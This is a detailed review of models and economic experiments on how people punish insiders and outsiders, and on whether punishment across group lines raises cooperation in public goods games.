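Punishing outsiders can benefit the punisher's group if groups fight. *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007) presents a model in which neither hostility to outsiders nor sacrifice for insiders could survive alone under conditions like those of early humans, but the two could evolve together by promoting war. Punishment of outsiders might spread in the same way. Suppose the richer of two groups wins a conflict, and a fine takes 0.4 from its target and 0.1 from the punisher. Each fine on an outsider then shifts the balance by 0.3 in favour of the punisher's group, whether the outsider cooperated or defected, so there is no reason to spare cooperators.

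*Explaining the evolution of parochial punishment in humans* (Dos Santos and Knoch, 2021) uses an agent-based simulation to study how third-party punishment evolves, including any bias against outsiders. When groups dealt with each other and then fought each other, punishment became spite against all outsiders. Punishment that was harsher on outsiders but still aimed at wrongdoers evolved in two other settings. In one, groups struggled against nature instead of each other, and it took many acts of punishment to enforce cooperation. In the other, each group fought a different group from the one it had dealt with.

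The bias probably arises because fining insiders also weakens one's own group. With the numbers above, the group loses 0.5 in total when it fines an insider, but only 0.1 when it fines an outsider. If the outsiders are partners rather than enemies, their cooperation is valuable and the group gains nothing by harming those who already cooperate. The difference in losses also adds up when enforcement takes many fines, which would fit the setting without conflict.

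Dos Santos and Knoch conclude that stable collaboration between groups is a key condition for this kind of punishment, and that conflict does not always produce it. In their model, people evolved to treat wrongdoers differently depending on their group. This difference is less extreme than the rule in Feng and colleagues' model, where insiders who defect go unpunished. The punishers were also third parties, whereas Feng and colleagues' cooperators share a pool with the people they fine and lose when those people defect. Neither model shows whether players in that position would come to fine only outsiders if they could also fine everyone or no one.

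## Whom people punish when they know the offender's group

In some experiments, participants learn which group an offender belongs to and then decide whether to pay to fine him, a choice that the models leave out. Most of these experiments use the third-party punishment game, in which the person deciding on the fine lost nothing from the offence.

In the standard version of the game, as Krasnow et al. (2016) describe it, a player called the dictator receives a sum such as $10 and can give any amount of it to a recipient. A third player learns what the dictator gave and can spend money to reduce his earnings. In a single anonymous game, if the players cared only about money, the third player would never punish and the dictator would keep the $10. In practice, third players often punish dictators who give little. Researchers treat such a dictator as an offender and the recipient as his victim,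 although the dictator has broken no promise.

An "insider" here is a member of the punisher's own group. There are four cases, because the offender and the victim can each be an insider or an outsider. Many experiments include only some of the four, which is part of the reason their results disagree.

### Two clans in Papua New Guinea

In 2006, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr published an experiment that covered all four cases. Their participants came from two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, and knew the clans of the two people they were playing with but not their identities. The dictator had 10 kina to divide. The punisher had 5 kina and could spend 0, 1 or 2 of them, and each kina spent took 3 from the dictator. Punishers chose how much to spend for each whole number of kina the dictator might give, from 0 to 10, before learning the actual amount.

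A dictator who gives nothing ends up with 7 kina if the punisher spends 1, and with 4 if the punisher spends 2. If he splits the money equally and isn't punished, he ends up with 5. Keeping everything therefore earns him less than an equal split only if the punisher spends more than about 1.7 kina on average, which is close to the maximum.

Punishers protected victims who belonged to their own clan much more than victims from the other clan, whichever clan the dictator came from. Dictators still expected leniency from punishers in their own clan, and broke the sharing norm more often when the punisher was a fellow clan member. This expectation weakens the threat of punishment even if it is mistaken.

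The three researchers also estimated what dictators would have given if they had expected no punishment. By this estimate, dictators would still have given 57% of the average gift when the recipient belonged to their clan, but only 20% when the recipient did not. However, dictators stated what punishment they expected only after deciding what to give, so some may have adjusted their stated expectations to fit their gifts.

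The rules in the models of earlier sections imply different responses to the four cases:

| Offender | Victim | Intergroup punishment | In-group policing | Punishers in Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Insider | none | punish | heavier |
| Insider | Outsider | none | punish | lighter |
| Outsider | Insider | punish | leave to his own group | heavier |
| Outsider | Outsider | punish | leave to his own group | lighter |

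Both rules depend on the offender's group, whereas the punishers in Papua New Guinea responded mainly to the victim's group. The second row matters most for peace between groups, because the policing Fearon and Laitin describe requires a group to punish members who cheat outsiders. Here the punishers were less willing to punish such members, but they played once and anonymously, so leaving an offender unpunished could not start the kind of quarrel that gives a group reason to police itself.

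People may also see nothing wrong with treating outsiders worse. In another experiment, participants could punish someone for favouring his own group. Members of the other group often did so, but members of the favoured group did not, and observers who belonged to neither group were seldom willing to pay to punish him.

### Evidence that people punish outsiders more

According to *The influence of social value orientation and group relations*, most studies find people more lenient towards insiders who break a norm. To isolate the effect of the offender's group, a study has to keep the victim's group the same. Li, Hu and Li (2023), in *Impact of Social Identity Complexity in Unfair Events on Intergroup Bias*, did this with 87 students in Shanghai, who formed two groups by choosing yellow or blue sticky notes. The victims belonged to neither group. The offenders were dictators who kept between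 60 and 90 of 100 tokens, and they were insiders, outsiders or unaffiliated. Participants had 50 tokens in each trial, and each token they spent on punishment took three from the dictator.

Participants punished dictators from another group most often, unaffiliated dictators less often, and dictators from their own group least often. With the other effects in the analysis set aside, the dictator's group accounted for 68% of the variance in how often people punished and 63% of the variance in how much they spent. These figures are very large for groups that had existed for at most a few hours. The dictators were fictitious, however, and each participant judged 36 unfair divisions in a row. Only the amounts and the description of the dictator changed, so the group labels must have been hard to ignore.

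People also favor their own group when they can compensate the victim instead of punishing the offender. *Intergroup bias influences third-party punishment and compensation* reports that 163 participants often chose not to punish insider dictators, but compensated victims from both groups. When an outsider wronged an insider, they punished as often as they compensated. In *小学高年级儿童认知共情对第三方惩罚群体偏好的影响*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 320 Chinese schoolchildren responding to dictators who kept 90 of 100. The children were more lenient to insider offenders and more protective of insider victims. Sixth-graders punished insiders more than younger children did, so their bias was weaker.

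Other experiments also found, as in Papua New Guinea, that the victim's group matters more than the offender's. In *Altruistic punishment in intergroup context* (2023), participants punished selfish people regardless of group, but punished more harshly when the victim was a member of their own group. A study of soldiers was a stronger test, because soldiers do not choose their platoons. Being assigned to a platoon made soldiers more willing to enforce cooperation towards fellow members, but did not make them punish outsiders vindictively.

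### Evidence that people punish insiders more

The best-known result in the other direction comes from Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura, in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies*. They told each of 90 students at Hokkaido University that they were in a group of four from their own faculty, and that a second group came from another faculty. The other seven players did not exist. Three members of each group received 200 yen and could pass some of it to the next member in a circle, and the experimenter doubled every gift. After two rounds as givers, participants watched a third round and could pay to fine any of the six givers, paying one yen for every three taken away.

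The least generous giver passed on 50 yen. For some participants he was an insider and for others an outsider. Shinada and colleagues analysed 87 participants, and separated those who had given everything in the second round from those who had kept something back. The table shows the share of each person's spending on punishment that went to the least generous giver, averaged over participants:

| | If he was an insider | If he was an outsider |
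|---|---|---|
| Participants who had given everything | 50.1% | 25.0% |
| Participants who had kept something | 22.0% | 45.1% |

Each difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly converted from the test statistics. Both are barely statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted only the first.

The generous participants' behaviour conflicts less with the clans' than it appears to. Gifts stayed within each group, so an insider who gave little had cheated another insider, and an outsider who gave little had cheated another outsider. The experiment therefore compares the first and last rows of the table of four cases. Punishers who cared only about protecting insiders, whatever the offender's group, would also have punished the insider more.

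This explanation doesn't work when the punishers are the victims. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In experiments where the sum was $20, Americans were more likely to reject slightly unfair offers from people of their own race than from people of another race. They were also more likely to reject such offers from members of their own college, especially if they identified strongly with it. The victim was the same person in every comparison, so people did hold insiders to a higher standard, at least when an offer was only slightly unfair.

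Research on the *black sheep effect*, the tendency to judge a misbehaving insider more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, seems to support this result, but it mostly measures opinions. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023), in *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, find that people judge insiders more harshly out of concern for their group's cohesion. In *What You Did Only Matters if You Are One of Us*, 86 students read about a student who hid library books. They recommended more severe punishment for a repeat offender than for a first-time offender when the offender was an insider, and anger explained part of the difference. The students did not have to pay for the punishment they recommended.

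The effect may also be weaker than these studies suggest. Six experiments in France and the United States were designed with enough participants to detect a modest difference, but found none. The combined effect was −0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06. This rules out all but a very small effect in the situations tested.

Meta-analyses cover related behaviour rather than fines. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) combines experiments on helping and finds a small to medium tendency to cooperate more with insiders. *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015) uses more than 1,100 effects to test theories of why people judge members of groups so favourably or unfavourably. We can't infer from either result how people punish, because someone who wants insiders to do well could either spare an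 insider who cheats or fine him for the sake of the other insiders.

### Favouritism, hostility and getting ahead

People who fine outsiders more than insiders may be favouring insiders or acting out of hostility to outsiders. To help distinguish these motives, Schiller et al. included unaffiliated players in a game where the victims were always insiders. Participants punished unaffiliated offenders more than insiders, which indicates favouritism towards insiders. They punished outsiders even more than unaffiliated offenders, which indicates hostility to outsiders.

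When the students in Shanghai were dictators themselves, they showed favouritism towards insiders and hostility towards outsiders in about equal measure. On average they gave 52 tokens to an insider, 42 to an unaffiliated player and 33 to an outsider. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes two reasons why people may treat insiders better. They may care more about insiders, or they may expect insiders to return the favour. A recipient in a dictator game cannot return anything, so the unequal gifts suggest that the students cared more about insiders.

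Li and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by telling half the participants five more things about each dictator, such as hometown and hobbies. They conclude that this weakened hostility but not favouritism, because informed participants punished outsiders less than uninformed participants did, and insiders about as much. But under the test they set out beforehand, favouritism disappears when people no longer punish insiders less than unaffiliated players. Informed participants no longer punished insiders less often than unaffiliated players, but they still punished outsiders more. The experiment shows that personal details can reduce bias, but it is less clear whether they reduce hostility or favouritism.

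People might also punish outsiders to come out ahead of them, a motive that Raihani and Bshary suspect is behind much punishment. Shinada and colleagues favour this explanation for the punishment of outsiders. Researchers can test it by changing the price of a fine, because a punisher who loses as much as the target cannot get ahead. When Shinada and other researchers repeated the experiment so that punishers paid one yen for each yen removed, punishment of outsiders fell sharply and punishment of insiders hardly changed.

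This replication was unpublished, but it is better evidence than the original experiment's questionnaire. In the questionnaire, participants who punished an insider more also reported more anger, a stronger sense of unfairness and more guilt at the thought of not punishing (correlations of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.35). For outsiders, the correlations were 0.07, −0.12 and 0.14. With 87 people divided between the two conditions, chance could easily explain all of these differences except the one for unfairness.

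The punishers in Papua New Guinea and Shanghai also paid 1 unit to remove 3 from the dictator, so a wish to get ahead of him could have contributed to their choices. That wish cannot explain why the punishers in Papua New Guinea cared so much about who the victim was, since the fine hurt the dictator equally whomever he had wronged. In Shanghai the victim never varied and no dictator divided the tokens fairly, so one cannot tell whether participants would have spared a fair outsider.

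### Standards for insiders

If people punish to uphold their group's standards, they should show the opposite bias and punish insiders more, because a group benefits when its own members cooperate. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* suggests why this bias may not appear in standard third-party games. The punisher in these games has had no chance to cooperate, so researchers cannot tell whether a cheat is being punished by a cooperator or by another cheat. Shinada and colleagues' experiment did record whether punishers cooperated, and it found opposite biases in cooperators and cheats. An experiment that mixed the two would find little bias, or the bias of whichever kind was more numerous.

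People may also punish to correct those they expect to deal with again, without thinking of the group. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* describes experiments in which participants knew how often their partners had broken norms with others. Participants punished defectors with whom they later tried to cooperate, and held back from punishing those they meant to avoid, even though those defectors could still cheat other people. They did not punish the worst offenders more. This fits the earlier condition under which punishers gain more than they lose by punishing. People who usually deal more with insiders might therefore punish insiders more by habit, even in a single anonymous game.

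### Fining a partner or leaving

People who are wronged can often leave the offender instead of punishing them. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, compared the two responses in online studies with 1,667 participants. In the first study, participants joined Team Cat or Team Owl according to the first word they saw in a puzzle. A partner then chose between two lotteries for dividing a dollar. One was more likely to give the partner everything and the other to split the dollar equally, but either could produce either outcome, so a partner who chose fairly could still leave the participant with nothing.

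Some participants could raise or lower the partner's pay by up to 30 cents. On average they subtracted 1 cent from insiders and 3 cents from outsiders. This difference is statistically reliable but small. An unequal outcome lowered the partner's pay by about 15 cents compared with an equal one, and a selfish choice lowered it by about 8 cents compared with a fair one.

Other participants could keep the partner for another round or ask for a new one. They kept 53% of insiders and 52% of outsiders. The second study grouped people by political opinion and included neutral partners. Average punishment was 0.29 for insiders, 0.33 for neutral partners and 0.42 for outsiders, so hostility towards outsiders contributed about twice as much to the gap as favouritism towards insiders. Participants rejected 44% of insiders, 45% of neutral partners and 47% of outsiders, and group membership again had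 no reliable effect on rejection.

Loustau and colleagues suggest that people punish partly to communicate what they will tolerate but choose partners for their own benefit, so a partner's group matters only if it predicts how the partner will behave. A partner's group was especially irrelevant in their studies because anyone who rejected an outsider got another outsider rather than a teammate. The studies therefore do not show that people are unbiased when they can choose between groups, as employers or landlords can.

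Participants did not replace outsiders more often than insiders who committed the same offence, so they did not see outsiders as a worse individual risk. Punishment was also free, so it was not costly punishment. People might not act on such a slight bias if they had to pay to punish.

In this study, people fined outsiders more than members of their own group but were no quicker to stop dealing with them. The tag models produce the opposite pattern, because individuals in them refuse to help outsiders but never fine them.

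### Fear of being next

An observer who has lost nothing may still worry about how the offender would treat him. According to what psychologists call the deterrence hypothesis, he punishes to protect himself from similar treatment. An offence should therefore alarm him most when he and the victim have the same relation to the offender. This is the case whenever the victim belongs to the observer's group, whether the offender is an outsider or a fellow member. But a fellow member who cheats an outsider may still treat his own group well, and an outsider who cheats one of his own people has not shown how he treats strangers.

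The hypothesis therefore predicts heavier punishment in the same two cases where the clans' punishers imposed it. With only two groups, a victim and an observer from the same group have the same relation to the offender, so a wish to protect insiders and a fear for oneself lead to the same choices.

Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, studied friends instead of groups. This can separate the two motives because a friend's friend may be a stranger. They asked Chinese undergraduates to imagine that the offender was either a stranger or a particular friend, whose name they wrote down. The offender divided 100 yuan. Participants had 50 yuan, and each yuan they spent removed 2 from the offender's share.

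Participants punished friends less than strangers, but they punished a friend more if he had cheated another of his friends than if he had cheated a stranger. More generally, they punished more when the offender had the same kind of relationship with the victim as with the participant. They also felt more threatened in these cases, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in punishment.

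Fear of the offender can explain why people treated the same friend differently depending on his victim, but favouritism towards him can't. People may also think it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger, whoever is watching. The threat ratings don't show which explanation is right, because participants gave them in the same session as their punishments and an act that seems worse may also seem more threatening. The scenarios were also imaginary, so nobody was in danger from the offender.

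The small bias in punishment that Loustau and colleagues found fits hostility, or a wish to send outsiders a message, better than it fits fear. The punisher was the victim and already knew how the partner had treated him, so if fear were the cause, the partner's group should have made no difference.

An experiment with three groups could test whether observers punish out of fear or to protect members of their own group. If a member of the second group cheats a member of the third, an observer from the first has no insider to protect but, like the victim, is an outsider to the offender. Observers would punish heavily if they were afraid, but not if they only wanted to protect insiders.

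### What a partial bias does in the model

None of these experiments supports the rule in Feng and colleagues' model that cooperators never punish their own group. The closest match among the models comes from two of Dos Santos and Knoch's settings, where third parties evolved to punish wrongdoers from both groups, but outsiders more harshly. This fits the experiments that keep the victim's group the same. The clans' protection of insider victims only loosely resembles behaviour in Wen and colleagues' lattice model, where players fine those who may be harming their neighbours.

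In Feng and colleagues' model, a partial bias against outsiders would hinder cooperation much less than a complete one. Suppose that cooperators punish outsiders at full strength but halve both the fine and its cost for insiders. In the earlier example of two equal groups with r = 2.5, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, 52% of each group must then cooperate at the start. The share is 64% if cooperators punish only outsiders and 46% if they punish both groups equally.

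Groups of unequal size benefit more. In the earlier example with a fine of 0.4 and a minority of one in ten, half-strength fines from his own group raise the expected loss of a lone defector in the majority from 0.16 to 0.88, which is more than anyone can save by defecting when r is above 1. If cooperators had the opposite bias and punished outsiders less, as the generous students in Hokkaido did, defectors in the minority would have the smallest expected loss, also 0.88.

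## Whether punishment across group lines raises contributions

In an experiment at Leiden University, punishment worked much worse in groups whose members came from two backgrounds, although the players were only slightly biased against outsiders. The calculation above suggests that such a mild bias should do little harm to cooperation.

The participants were 144 first-year students of psychology or pedagogy, who played a public goods game in 36 fixed groups of four. In half the groups, all four studied the same subject, and in the other half, two studied each. Players knew one another's subjects but not their names. In each round, a player could either keep 20 units or contribute all of them. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group, so players got back 8 units of their own contribution and lost 12. Each group played 20 rounds with punishment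 and 20 without. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target, who learned only the total loss and not who had imposed it. The share of players who contributed was as follows.

| Group | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 63.5% | 80.1% |
| Two subjects | 62.7% | 67.2% |

Without punishment, students contributed almost the same amount whether or not half their group studied a different subject. The two kinds of group differed only when students could fine each other.

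Punishment probably made both kinds of group poorer. In the mixed groups, the extra contributions were worth about 0.5 units per player per round, but fines and the cost of imposing them destroyed about 5.7. Groups with a single subject spent about as much on punishment and gained about 1.7 from the extra contributions.

### Can a small bias do so much damage?

In the mixed groups, players fined someone from the other subject in 20.2% of cases and someone from their own in 17.7%. On average they spent 0.487 units fining each outsider and 0.439 fining each insider. This gap was about the same whether or not the target had contributed, so players were not applying a stricter standard to outsiders.

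A bias of this kind barely changes the incentive to contribute. Each player in a mixed group lost an extra 0.29 units per round to the bias of the two outsiders. Players lost this amount whether they contributed or kept the money, and it was far less than the 12 units that a free rider saved.

A second difference between the groups, in who was fined, is a better explanation. Across all groups, the odds of a fine were about 5.5 times higher for players who had not contributed than for those who had. This ratio was about two and a half times as large in the uniform groups as in the mixed ones. Total punishment was similar, so contributors in mixed groups received a larger share of it, and contributing protected them less from fines.

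Low cooperation could also partly explain the weaker link between contributions and fines. Free riders can punish too, and they may fine contributors out of revenge, as players did in the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues. The experimenters assigned students to groups at random, so mixing the subjects did make punishment less effective, but how it did so is less certain. Players might also have suspected prejudice when they were fined, even though they couldn't see who had fined them.

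Two follow-up experiments examined the bias more closely. In the first, 276 students played once in groups of six, three from each academic subject, and could fine the members of another such group. They fined outsiders in 35.6% of cases and insiders in 33.2%, again regardless of what the target had contributed. The targets would learn each punisher's subject, so the students could have built a reputation among insiders by punishing only outsiders who gave little, but they did not.

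The second follow-up had 179 participants, who judged members of mixed groups and also of groups with only one subject:

| Group judged | Fined insiders | Fined outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Two subjects together | 36.7% | 40.5% |
| One subject only | 39.3% | 39.5% |

The bias in how often students punished almost disappeared when insiders and outsiders were in separate groups, which is evidence against a general dislike of students from the other subject. About two thirds of the gap in mixed groups came from leniency towards insiders and the rest from extra punishment of outsiders. The Leiden researchers conclude that people use punishment to mark the boundary between "us" and "them". These follow-ups confirm the bias, but they do not show that it reduces cooperation, because nobody could change their contributions in response to a fine.

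### Ethnic groups in Yunnan

Villagers in southwestern China were also lenient towards insiders. Mantilla, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran a public goods game with 576 people from the Dai, Han, Hani and Bulang ethnic groups (*Favoring your in-group can harm both them and you*). They played in groups of four for five rounds. Players had 10 points per round, and each point they contributed gave half a point to every group member. Players could then give each of the others a "disapproval card", which took 2 points from the sender and 5 from the recipient.

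In mixed groups, players were about 5 percentage points less likely to punish a member of their own ethnic group who had given less than they had than to punish an outsider who had done the same. As in Leiden, most of this gap came from leniency towards insiders. The average contributions were:

| Composition of the group | Participants | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|
| All from one ethnic group | 300 | 6.42 |
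| Two from each of two groups | 236 | 6.36 |
| Three from one and one from another | 40 | 4.73 |

Mantilla and colleagues argue that majority members in the unbalanced groups contributed less because they expected leniency from each other. But the direct effect of the leniency they measured is small. A player with two lenient insiders in the group would expect to lose about half a point less in fines, while giving nothing instead of everything saves 5 points. Leniency also barely changed the incentive to give more. For each extra point by which someone fell short of the punisher's contribution, the chance of a card rose by about 3 percentage points, for insiders and outsiders alike.

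Contributions in the unbalanced groups were already low in the first round, before anyone had received a card. People may have expected more leniency than they later got, but there were only ten such groups, and their members also had different experiences beforehand. Everyone had first played a trust game, in which one person decides how much money to entrust to another. Because of a matching error, 84% of the people in single-ethnicity groups had been the senders, compared with 12% in mixed groups. Adjusting for what people did in the trust game reduces the estimated shortfall in unbalanced groups from 1.5 points to about 1, and the first-round shortfall is no longer statistically reliable.

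The balanced groups are better evidence. They had a similar bias and contributed almost exactly as much as single-ethnicity groups. But all the groups could punish, so the experiment does not show how much punishment raised contributions.

### When people punish their own side in front of outsiders

*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports a different bias in an experiment with Spanish Roma, or Gitanos. In it, 320 people from five small towns near Granada played a single round in groups of four. Each player had €10, and each euro contributed returned 50 cents to every member of the group. Some groups were all Gitano or all non-Gitano, and others had two of each. In the mixed groups, coloured scarves let players infer which ethnic group each contribution came from, but not which person.

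Gitanos hardly ever punished free riders when everyone in the group was Gitano. In mixed groups, Gitano men punished free riders severely, and punished Gitano free riders more than non-Gitano ones. Non-Gitano men also aimed more of their punishment at Gitano free riders, although probably for different reasons. The researchers suggest that Gitanos wanted to protect their ethnic group's reputation, while other Spaniards enforced a general rule of cooperation and had a negative stereotype of Gitanos.

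The presence of outsiders led the Gitanos to punish their own free riders, which resembles the in-group policing that Fearon and Laitin describe. However, contributions did not detectably increase. Players gave well over 60% of their money on average, with no significant difference between uniform and mixed groups or between Gitanos and others.

Gitanos in uniform groups contributed this much while expecting little punishment, so something else must have motivated them. The experiment had only one round, so nobody could react to a fine. It measured how people responded to the threat of punishment, but it had no comparison groups without that threat.

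### A local fund and a shared fund

Players in all these games had only one fund to contribute to. Groups within a larger community often have their own projects too. For example, two villages might share an irrigation channel while each maintains its own well. If a villager works only on his village's well, his neighbours see him as a cooperator, but the other village sees him as a free rider.

In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) studied this situation with 120 students in Japan. They randomly split each group of six into two subgroups of three and kept the groups together for 20 rounds. In each round, each player had 40 points to keep, give to a local fund for their subgroup, or give to a shared fund for all six. Each point in the local fund returned two thirds of a point to each subgroup member, and each point in the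 shared fund returned half a point to each of the six. Keeping a point was therefore best for the player, giving it to the local fund was best for the subgroup, and giving it to the shared fund was best for the whole group.

In half the groups, players also received 20 points per round that they could keep or use to fine any of the other five, at the usual rate of three points deducted for each point spent. Contributions to the shared fund rose from 21.0% of the points without punishment to 43.8% with it. Contributions to the local fund rose less, from 26.4% to 31.0%, and the share that players kept fell by half.

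Players spent an average of 0.59 points fining each insider and 0.49 fining each outsider, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both insiders and outsiders mainly fined people who gave little to the shared fund. Insiders also fined those who gave little to the local fund, but the evidence that outsiders did so is weaker. A player could therefore reduce the expected fines from both by giving more to the shared fund.

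Net earnings did not differ significantly between groups with and without punishment, but with only ten groups of each kind, this is weak evidence that they were equal. The average contributions imply that players earned about 67 points per round without punishment and about 87 with it, before subtracting about 11 for fines and the points spent imposing them. Punishment may therefore have raised earnings by about 9 points per round, but groups probably varied too much for the experiment to detect it.

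The averages also combine groups that behaved differently. With punishment, some settled on giving to the shared fund and others on giving to their local funds. Punishment reduced selfishness in most groups but did not always lead them to the best outcome for everyone.

### Why experience mattered in the Netherlands

*Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar Dutch experiment, in which punishment increased cooperation only among players who had first played in an undivided group. *Cooperation in changing groups* (Otten, 2023) gives a longer account of the same experiment. The 220 participants played in groups of four, and in the divided version each group consisted of two pairs. Each unit contributed to a pair's local fund returned 0.7 to each member of the pair, and each unit contributed to the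 shared fund returned 0.5 to each of the four players.

Some participants played ten rounds of this game first. Others began with ten rounds in which all four players belonged to the same local group, so the local fund benefited everyone and was the best choice for the group. The experimenters then swapped two members of each group with two from another, which made undivided groups divided and divided groups undivided. The table compares how much players gave in the divided games, as a share of what they could give.

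| Players | Shared fund, without and with punishment | Local fund, without and with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 21% and 44% | 26% and 31% |
| Dutch, divided game first | 41% and 42% | 36% and 42% |
| Dutch, after an undivided game | 42% and 74% | 25% and 17% |

Kitakaji and Inaba suggest that their larger groups and longer game made cooperation harder, so players relied more on punishment. The table supports part of this explanation. With punishment, the Japanese students and the inexperienced Dutch players gave almost the same proportion of their money to the shared fund, so the two experiments differ mainly in how much people gave without punishment. The inexperienced Dutch players already gave 77% of their money to one fund or the other, which left little room for total giving to increase.

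Players could still have moved money from the local fund to the shared one. Otten and colleagues think they didn't because they disagreed about what they ought to do. Moving a unit from the local to the shared fund adds 0.6 to the total earnings of the four players but takes 0.4 from the giver's own pair. Outsiders might therefore fine a player for giving locally, while the other member of the pair might fine the same player for giving to everyone. Because the fines were anonymous, the player would not know which choice was being punished.

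The pattern of fines fits this explanation. Among inexperienced players, those who gave everything to the local fund received about as much punishment as those who gave nothing, 1.04 points against 0.99. Among experienced players, the figures were 1.53 and 0.40. Experienced players imposed 2.36 points of punishment for giving nothing to the shared fund and none for giving everything. Inexperienced players also punished more often, and some who had given generously to the shared fund gave less after being fined.

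Otten also describes a more direct measure, in which players earned money shortly before the last round of each game for correctly stating what others in their group considered appropriate. Players agreed less in divided groups than in undivided ones, except when they had experience and could punish. But they answered after nine rounds of play, so successful cooperation may have produced the agreement instead of following from it.

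The researchers had expected experience to have the opposite effect, because they thought players from undivided groups would keep giving to their local fund out of habit. These players may instead have learned a more general rule, which was to give to whichever fund benefited everyone and fine those who did not. Players whose experience did not include punishment gave no more to the shared fund than beginners did.

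It remains unclear which part of their earlier experience helped the experienced players. They had learned how to punish, had seen punishment work, and had already cooperated with one of the other three members. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some players practise punishment in an unrelated game, and others play in an undivided group before starting the divided game with three strangers.

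The dissertation concludes that groups must first solve a single-group problem to succeed, but the published article only calls this helpful. The Japanese results support the article's wording, because those students succeeded without that practice. In their game, though, each point moved to the shared fund raised total earnings by a full point instead of 0.6, which may have made it easier to agree on the shared fund.

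### Fair shares when members are unequal

Members can also disagree when there is only one fund, if they differ in what they can give or gain. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, asked 225 students what uninvolved observers would consider fair in groups of three. When all three members were alike, 59% said that everybody should give everything, compared with 31% when one member benefited more than the others from each contribution.

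They then had 210 other people play ten rounds, with or without punishment. Members normally had 20 points per round and received half a point for each point contributed. In two kinds of unequal group, one member had 40 points instead. This richer member could contribute all 40 in one version, but only 20 in the other. In a third kind, everyone had 20 points but one member received 0.75 for each point contributed. Average contributions were:

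| Group | Member | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | everyone | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| One richer, may give up to 20 | poorer | 6.8 | 15.7 |
| | richer | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| One richer, may give up to 40 | poorer | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| | richer | 9.1 | 28.3 |
| One benefits more | ordinary | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| | high benefit | 9.9 | 14.6 |

Punishment also raised contributions when wealth was unequal. Reuben and Riedl inferred which standard players enforced from how fines varied with the contributions of both punisher and target. When the richer member could give 40, both that member and the others fined as if the richer member should give twice as much. When nobody could give more than 20, they all enforced equal contributions, although this left the richer member much better off.

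Punishment had the weakest effect when one member benefited more from contributions than the others did. In those groups, each side enforced the standard that suited it. Members with the higher benefit fined the others as if everyone should give the same amount, whereas the others fined them as if they should give twice as much. If everyone gives 10 points, the member with the higher benefit earns 32.5 and the others earn 25 each. If that member gives 20 instead, all three earn 30.

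This disagreement probably explains some of the weaker effect, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimates come from groups that seldom reached full contributions, and the condition with unequal benefits had only six such groups. When Reuben and Riedl included the successful groups, the ordinary members' standard moved closer to equal contributions. Even so, contributions with punishment were lowest in the unequal-benefits condition, despite being relatively high without it, so a lack of room for improvement cannot fully explain the weaker effect.

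### What the successful groups had in common

Punishment worked best where players could reduce their expected fines by contributing more, whichever group imposed them. Experienced Dutch players could do this by giving to the shared fund, and the richer members of Reuben and Riedl's groups by giving twice as much as the others. Most of the Japanese groups also developed a standard, though not always the best one.

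Fines can lose this connection to contributions in at least two ways. In the Dutch groups without experience, and probably in the groups with unequal benefits, players disagreed about what a good contribution was. Such disagreement cannot explain the result in Leiden, where players could only give everything or nothing and everyone benefited equally. The mixed groups there fined free riders more than contributors, but the difference was too small.

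The type of group may also matter. Kitakaji and Inaba assigned students to groups at random, while the Leiden students had chosen their subjects and felt much closer to others in the same subject. Weak group identities might have helped the Japanese students punish impartially. But ethnic identity in Yunnan was at least as strong as the Leiden students' identity, and balanced groups there contributed as much as uniform ones. A direct test would use a game with two funds and group players either at random or by an identity they already had.

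None of these experiments tests the rule in Feng and colleagues' model that cooperators fine only outsiders. In the experiments that measured how punishment affected contributions, players could fine anyone in their working group. In the Leiden follow-ups, participants could fine only members of a different working group, but some of those members shared their subject. The experiments therefore show how people punish in divided groups when they can choose their targets, but they cannot confirm or refute the model's predictions about reciprocal enforcement.

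A suitable experiment would put two pairs in each group of four and compare four rules. Players could fine nobody, anybody, only the two members of the other pair, or two of the other three members chosen at random. The last rule controls for the number of targets, which matters here as it did in the models. With the payoffs used in Leiden, a free rider saves 12 units by not contributing. Three punishers can cancel that gain by taking 4 units each, but two would have to take 6 each. If fining only the other pair worked less well than fining two random members, one possible reason is that players see every fine as an attack by the other side.
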